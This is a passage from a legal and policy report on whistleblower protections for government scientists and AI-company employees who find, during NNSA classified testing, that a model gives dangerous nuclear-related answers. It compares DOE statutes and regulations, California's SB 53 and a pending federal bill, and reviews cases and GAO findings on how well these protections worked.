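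If that fails, the scientist can send higher management a short memo: "I submitted a finding about model M on date D. I have no confirmation that anyone passed it on. The release is planned for date E." The memo doesn't describe the finding, but it reveals that a tester found something in M worth reporting, so the scientist should treat it as potentially classified until a derivative classifier has reviewed it.

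The scientist must not take the transcript home or call a friend at the developer. Even saying "I would delay the release if I were you" could reveal that NNSA's testers had found something serious. The scientist also must not post a vague warning online, because readers who know where the scientist works may guess what it means.

With ten days left, it makes sense for the scientist to call the Inspector General and higher management at the same time. On the open line, the scientist should ask only for urgent secure intake and save the details for the secure conversation. The Inspector General can also identify cleared staff on the right congressional committee. A classification challenge would not help, because the scientist does not object to the secrecy of X, and the first response might arrive 50 days after the release.

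It is unclear whether the Inspector General could treat the silence as wrongdoing. No public rule requires NNSA to pass a warning to a developer by a deadline, so a slow response may not violate any regulation. Failing to deliver a serious warning might be gross mismanagement, but Part 1044 does not define that term. The scientist's case would be stronger if NNSA had promised the developer prompt reports, or if an official had deliberately withheld the finding.

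The Inspector General can investigate how NNSA handled the warning but cannot order a private company to delay a release. NNSA's tests are voluntary, so the developer might release M even after reading the warning. Part 1044 has no emergency exception that would let the scientist skip the classification review and tell the developer directly. The public could therefore be using M before anyone who can delay its release has read about X.

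## Protection from retaliation, and who falls outside it

A scientist who takes an unanswered warning to the Inspector General may anger the people who control their job and clearance. Several laws forbid employers from punishing people for such reports. The one that Congress wrote for classified information at DOE, section 6242 of Title 10, protects a weapons scientist much better than it protects an employee of an AI company.

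### The statute for classified disclosures

Congress passed the law in October 1999 as section 3164 of a defense authorization act. It appeared in Title 42 and then Title 50 before moving to Title 10. The wording did not change in that last move, so older decisions about the law are still relevant.

Under the current U.S. Code, DOE and its contractors may not discharge, demote or otherwise discriminate against a covered employee in reprisal for a protected disclosure. The employee must be "engaged in the defense activities of the Department" and must have met the statute's conditions on security, recipients and evidence.

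The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the information shows wrongdoing. A tester who reasonably concludes from a classified result that an official misled Congress is still protected if an investigator later clears the official. The requirement of "direct and specific evidence" is harder to satisfy. An email showing when a manager received a warning would probably qualify, but a rumor that someone had hidden a test result would not.

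Part 1044 of the Code of Federal Regulations makes protection depend on following its procedures, including the duty to consult the Inspector General first, with no exception for minor mistakes. An employer could therefore argue that a scientist lost protection by printing a document on an unapproved copier, even if it was the right document and went to the right committee.

An employee who suffers a reprisal can complain to the Director of DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals. Unless the Director finds the complaint frivolous, the office investigates and sends its report to the employee, the contractor and the Secretary of Energy. If the Secretary finds that a contractor has carried out a reprisal, he or she must order the contractor to remedy it. If the contractor disobeys, the Secretary may sue, and a court can award compensatory and punitive damages.

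The employee has much less control over this process than a plaintiff has over an ordinary lawsuit. Section 6242 does not guarantee a hearing, set a deadline for the investigation or the Secretary's decision, or let the employee sue to enforce an order. When the employee works directly for DOE, the Secretary also judges the conduct of the Secretary's own department.

### Whether an AI company is a DOE contractor

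Section 6242 does not define "contractor", but Part 1044 defines it broadly. The term includes any commercial entity or individual that "has executed an agreement with the Federal Government" to perform under a contract, license or other agreement. The definition does not require payment, so Anthropic's formal agreement with NNSA appears to meet it.

An AI company's employee may therefore have a fairly good claim to count as a contractor's employee here, though it is uncertain whether the same agreement exposes them to prosecution under section 2277.

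The Code of Federal Regulations' *Who must follow the requirements contained in this part?* (2001) limits the procedure to employees of DOE "or one of its contractors". A developer whose only agreement is with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would probably fall outside it. The definition of a contractor also covers entities "at any tier", so it could include an outside evaluator working as a subcontractor on a DOE agreement, but not one that the developer hired for its own purposes.

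A federal court could read "contractor" more narrowly, because judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. However, the Office of Hearings and Appeals would decide first, and as part of DOE it would apply DOE's definition.

### Whether testing a model is a defense activity

The second condition is harder for a company employee to meet. Part 1044 defines defense activities as DOE activities that support:

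- the production, testing, maintenance, use, transport or retirement of nuclear weapons or their components, along with similar work on them;
- the production, use or transport of nuclear material for military purposes;
- the safeguarding of activities, equipment or facilities that support the production of nuclear weapons or the material for them.

In the definition, "testing" means testing weapons. NNSA tests commercial models to find out whether they could help others acquire weapons. Preventing that is nonproliferation work, which the definition does not mention.

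An employee could argue under the third item that stopping a chatbot from revealing weapon designs safeguards the weapons program. But the item refers to safeguarding activities, equipment and facilities, which sounds more like guarding a plant than checking a model's answers.

The employee could also argue that Part 1044 is narrower than the statute it implements. In a separate law on nuclear waste, Congress counted "verification and control technology" and "defense research and development" among atomic energy defense activities. NNSA's model tests would fit those categories more easily. The argument is reasonable, but an employee deciding whether to risk a career cannot know in advance that it will succeed.

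Whether the statute covers an employee depends on the employee's work, not the subject of the disclosure. A laboratory scientist who maintains warheads for most of the year and spends a few weeks testing models is engaged in defense activities on any reading of the statute. An NNSA official who works only on nonproliferation has a weaker claim. The claim of a company employee whose only connection with DOE is the model test depends entirely on the two arguments above.

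Holding a clearance may not be enough to bring someone under the statute's protection. In *Joseph P. Carson* (2000), a DOE safety engineer argued before the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals that his Q clearance meant the statute covered him. The office assumed he was covered, without deciding the point, and dismissed his complaint for other reasons.

### What the Carson decision left open

Carson's complaint was the first under the statute. He alleged that a senior official had retaliated against him by keeping him out of jobs in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. None of the information he had disclosed was classified, and he had written to Congress that his work "has almost never involved classified information".

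The office found the complaint legally frivolous, meaning that the statute did not cover it. The office relied on the report of the House and Senate negotiators who settled the statute's final text. According to that report, the law protects people who disclose "information relating to the protection of classified information".

A strict reading of that phrase would exclude most concerns about a nuclear-risk test. For example, if an official concealed a classified result from the people deciding whether to release a model, the problem would be dishonesty or poor management, not a failure to protect secrets. A report that a public model was giving out Restricted Data would still qualify.

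A less strict reading is more natural. Section 6242 protects disclosures of "classified or other information", and the negotiators' phrase may have been meant to limit only the "other" information. Part 1044, which DOE issued about seven months after the Carson decision, covers any classified information that gives evidence of the listed wrongdoing. Carson had disclosed nothing classified, so the office did not have to decide what would happen to someone who had. A tester with a classified transcript is in a better position than Carson was, but an employer could still cite the decision.

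Section 6242 does not list danger, so under either reading it does not protect a tester who reports only a danger. For example, if a developer lawfully released a model after NNSA had warned it, a laboratory could dismiss a tester for reporting the danger, and the tester would have no claim under the statute. Other laws do cover reports of danger.

### How the alternatives compare

The Department of Energy lists 13 laws, regulations and orders that either protect employees who raise concerns or provide ways to raise them. It also lists eight other statutes, most of them environmental. Few of these were written with classified work or AI in mind. The table compares section 6242 with the five protections most relevant to a nuclear-risk test, one of which is only a bill.

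| Protection | People covered | Classified content | Recipients | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 6242 | DOE and contractor employees engaged in defense activities | Expressly covered if the employee follows the security rules | Inspector General, FBI, the right congressional committees, others the Secretary designates | Secretary orders the reprisal undone and may sue a contractor |
| 10 CFR Part 708 | Employees of contractors whose work relates directly to DOE sites | No protection if the employee disclosed it improperly | DOE officials, members of Congress, officials who oversee the site, the employer | Reinstatement, back pay and other relief |
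| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees | Creates no new right to disclose it | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, responsible company managers | Agency order, or a lawsuit if relief is refused or late |
| 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) | Federal and contractor employees whose clearance or access is at stake | Lawful disclosures only | Supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general, the intelligence committees | Administrative appeal to restore access and compensate the employee |
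| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who work on serious safety risks | Creates no right to disclose it | State attorney general, federal authorities, responsible people in the company | Lawsuit, with court orders and attorney's fees |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and individual contractors of AI companies | Creates no special route for it | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, the employer | Labor Department complaint, then a possible jury trial |

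The most useful additional protection for laboratory scientists is **Part 708** of the Code of Federal Regulations, the *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program*. It protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger" to employees or to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. Unlike section 6242, it also protects reports to the employer.

10 CFR Part 708 bars a retaliation complaint if the employee "improperly disclosed Restricted Data" in making the report, but it does not exclude classified reports made properly. A scientist could therefore file a complaint if they faced reprisal for telling a cleared NNSA official about a model's dangerous answer, provided they used an approved system and both had a need to know.

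The employee must normally file a complaint within 90 days of learning of the reprisal. The employee must sign it, and the employer receives a copy, so the employee cannot stay anonymous. An investigator examines the case, and an administrative judge then holds a hearing. A decision by the Department of Energy (2026) lists reinstatement, back pay and preference for a transfer among the possible remedies.

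Part 708 defines contractor more narrowly than Part 1044 does. It covers "a seller of goods or services" under a DOE contract or subcontract whose work is directly related to activities at sites DOE owns or leases. A developer that lets NNSA test its model without payment is not a seller. OpenAI's supply of models to Los Alamos and the use of Claude at Lawrence Livermore look more like sales for work at such a site. Employees of a company that sells to the weapons laboratories may therefore have protection that employees of a company that only volunteers for tests do not.

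Section 4712 also covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, and it protects employees of any federal contractor or grantee. A similar law, 10 U.S.C. 4701, covers employees of Defense Department contractors. An unpaid testing agreement might not count as a contract under either law, but a developer that also sells to the government probably qualifies through those sales.

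A recent decision shows that section 4712 offers strong protection but can work slowly. Stephen Christopher helped manage records for TFE, a subcontractor at DOE's nuclear waste repository in New Mexico. In 2019 he reported that the company had been destroying records without proof of the required approval. On January 8, 2020, he told his managers that he had gone to DOE's Inspector General and the National Archives. TFE put him on leave the next day and later dismissed him. DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals ruled in *In the Matter of Stephen Christopher* (2026) that he was entitled to relief. It issued the ruling in September 2026, more than six and a half years after he first contacted the Inspector General.

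Under section 4712, an employee has three years to file a complaint. An employee who has had no order after 210 days can generally sue the contractor and ask for a jury trial.

The order in which employees file complaints can matter. An employee cannot bring a Part 708 complaint if they are pursuing the same facts under "State or other applicable law", unless the Inspector General has made an initial inquiry under section 4712 and decided not to continue. Section 6242 might count as other applicable law, even though its text calls its protections independent. A scientist who files under section 6242 because it seems best suited to classified evidence could therefore lose the right to a Part 708 hearing.

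**Section 3341(j)** forbids agency officials to revoke a person's security clearance, or threaten to, in retaliation for a lawful disclosure to a listed recipient. The person can appeal within the agency and then ask for review by a panel of inspectors general, but courts are very reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions. The provision restrains only government officials. If an AI company took an employee off classified work and stopped supporting their clearance, the employee would probably have to rely on another law for protection.

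**SB 53**, California's law on frontier AI, has been in force since January 2026. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at developers that train the largest models, whether or not the company works with the government. A member of a nuclear safeguards team would probably qualify. An engineer who finds an alarming answer while fixing a software fault might not, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of law.

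The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which includes a model giving expert-level help with a nuclear weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form. Without access to classification guides or NNSA's findings, an employee may struggle to judge how far an answer goes beyond public sources. The law reduces this difficulty by requiring only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists.

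SB 53 lists the state attorney general as a recipient of employee reports, but a state law cannot authorize that office to receive Restricted Data. An employee could therefore give the office only an unclassified account. The same limit applies to the anonymous internal reporting channel that the largest developers must provide.

**The AI Whistleblower Protection Act** would fill much of the remaining gap. Senator Charles Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and House members introduced a companion bill. It would protect employees who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They would not need to work for a government contractor or have a safety job. Remedies would include reinstatement and twice the lost pay, and employers could not use arbitration agreements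 to avoid these remedies. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

### When the employer blames the handling of information

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and responded that talking to METR was his job. The researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about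 safety concerns or speaking out".

No public information indicates that the dispute involved Restricted Data or other classified information. The dispute shows only that an employer can cite the handling of sensitive information as its reason for dismissing people who work on safety. None of the protections in the table lists a private evaluator such as METR as a recipient of reports, so an employee who wants to be protected should also report to a recipient on the list.

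In Christopher's case, TFE's president blamed "demeaning" emails to a colleague. The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals could read the emails because they were ordinary business messages, and it disagreed. The same kind of dispute would be harder to resolve after a classified test. If the employee broke a security rule, Part 708 may bar the complaint and section 6242 may not apply, even if the employer's true motive was to silence a critic. If the employee followed the rules, the proof may be in classified files that the employee can no longer see.

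Consulting the Inspector General first also helps in such a dispute, because the office's advice is evidence that the tester tried to follow the rules.

Leaving out classified details creates a different problem, because a vague report may not count as a protected disclosure. Christopher also claimed he had reported "significant violations" to a DOE records officer at a meeting. The officer remembered only complaints about an employee's competence, and Christopher conceded that he had not explained how the employee's conduct broke the records rules. The office found that he had not proved he made a protected disclosure at the meeting. A tester who tells a manager only that "a result needs attention" could have the same problem.

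Naming the broken rule avoids this. The statement "The agreement required us to report this finding within five days, and nobody did" describes the breach without revealing anything about component Q, though it still needs a classification review.

### How well DOE's protections worked

In July 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published *Department of Energy*, a critical review of how DOE protected its contractors' employees from retaliation. GAO examined 87 complaints that employees at 10 large sites had filed under Part 708 between fiscal years 2009 and 2014. The sample did not represent every DOE site.

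GAO looked more closely at 30 randomly chosen cases and found that 22 of the employees appeared to have no lawyer, while lawyers had submitted 26 of the employers' responses. DOE generally reimbursed a contractor's legal costs unless the contractor lost, but employees who hired a lawyer might have to pay the fees themselves.

In one case, an employee alleged that a contractor had allowed changes to classified nuclear weapon drawings without the approved paperwork. The Office of Hearings and Appeals dismissed his complaint because the alleged facts did not support a plausible claim of wrongdoing. DOE's Inspector General later found that the contractor had done what he described. The matter was serious, but the employee had not presented it in a form that the procedure recognized.

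Employees who won their cases were not guaranteed a remedy either. In 1998 a federal court dismissed a suit by an employee who wanted DOE to enforce a $300,000 award against a contractor. The judge called the version of Part 708 then in force "a mere milquetoast of a regulation". DOE revised the rule the following year, but GAO found in 2016 that employees still had no way to enforce an order. Under section 4712, by contrast, an employee can go to court to enforce an order.

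DOE also did little to penalize contractors for unlawful retaliation, and had issued only two violation notices for it in 20 years. Contractors' surveys of whether staff felt free to speak sometimes had response rates as low as about 5 percent, partly because employees doubted that their answers would be anonymous. At the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, organizers abandoned the first attempt at a survey after discovering that they could link people to their answers.

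Some internal reporting programs belonged to the legal or human resources departments that defend the company against employees' claims. One program manager told GAO that after she confirmed an employee's report of safety violations, the company's top lawyer pressed her to change her conclusion. AI companies that set up channels for nuclear concerns could easily make the same mistake of placing them in these departments.

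GAO made six recommendations. Senator Grassley (2024) complained in a letter to the Secretary of Energy that three were still open as of April 2024. GAO now lists four as implemented and one, which calls for independent checks on whether employees feel free to raise concerns, as partly addressed. DOE carried out 11 safety-related assessments in fiscal 2025 and planned to report in 2026 on the lessons from its survey reviews.

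GAO closed the remaining recommendation as not implemented. GAO had asked DOE to evaluate section 4712, then a temporary program due to end in January 2017, and DOE completed only part of the evaluation. Congress made the program permanent in December 2016, although GAO's status note describes it as expired. Christopher won his case under section 4712 in 2026.

These findings are a decade old, and DOE has changed some of the rules since. In 2017 it confirmed that it could fine contractors for retaliation that concerns nuclear safety. That power may not cover retaliation over a model's answers, because it concerns the safety of nuclear operations. The Department of Energy's *Revisions to the DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019) updated parts of Part 708. GAO's review is better evidence of the difficulties an employee could face than of how often they occur today.

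### The attempt to give Part 708 an expiry date

DOE's rule of May 29, 2026, on expiry dates would have set Part 708 to expire after one year and Part 1045 after five (Department of Energy, 2026). DOE gave the longer period to rules that help protect personnel, facilities, materials and information. It did not separately explain why Part 708, which protects contractors' employees, should have only one year.

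DOE could have extended each regulation repeatedly, by up to five years at a time. It argued that an expiry date would force it to review old regulations, and promised to ask for public comments before letting any of them lapse. DOE called the rule noncontroversial and planned for it to take effect on July 13 unless it received significant objections.

Fourteen state attorneys general objected in *Comments on Direct Final Rule Entitled “Zero-Based Regulating”* (2026) that the rule covered more than 500 regulations, and that DOE had not explained what any of them did or what would happen without them. They called the result "a regulatory repeal with a delayed effective date". Their objections were mainly about procedure and did not discuss whistleblowers. DOE withdrew the rule on July 9.

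The withdrawal left the companion proposal pending. The Department of Energy (2026) had published the proposal alongside the rule, with identical changes. As of July, the department had not announced a date for a final decision, according to Foley & Lardner. The one-year period would start only when a final rule took effect, so Part 708 could not expire under the proposal before July 2027.

Part 1044 is not on the list, probably because DOE did not issue it under any of the five energy statutes that the plan covers. Congress also requires DOE to have regulations for the security of disclosures under section 6242. Sections 6242 and 4712 would remain if Part 708 lapsed, but laboratory employees would lose the hearing before an administrative judge and a protection that covers lawful classified reports of danger. DOE could also find it harder to fine contractors for retaliation, because its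 power to fine them depends on the prohibition in Part 708. If Part 1045 lapsed too, employees would lose its ban on retribution for challenging a classification decision.
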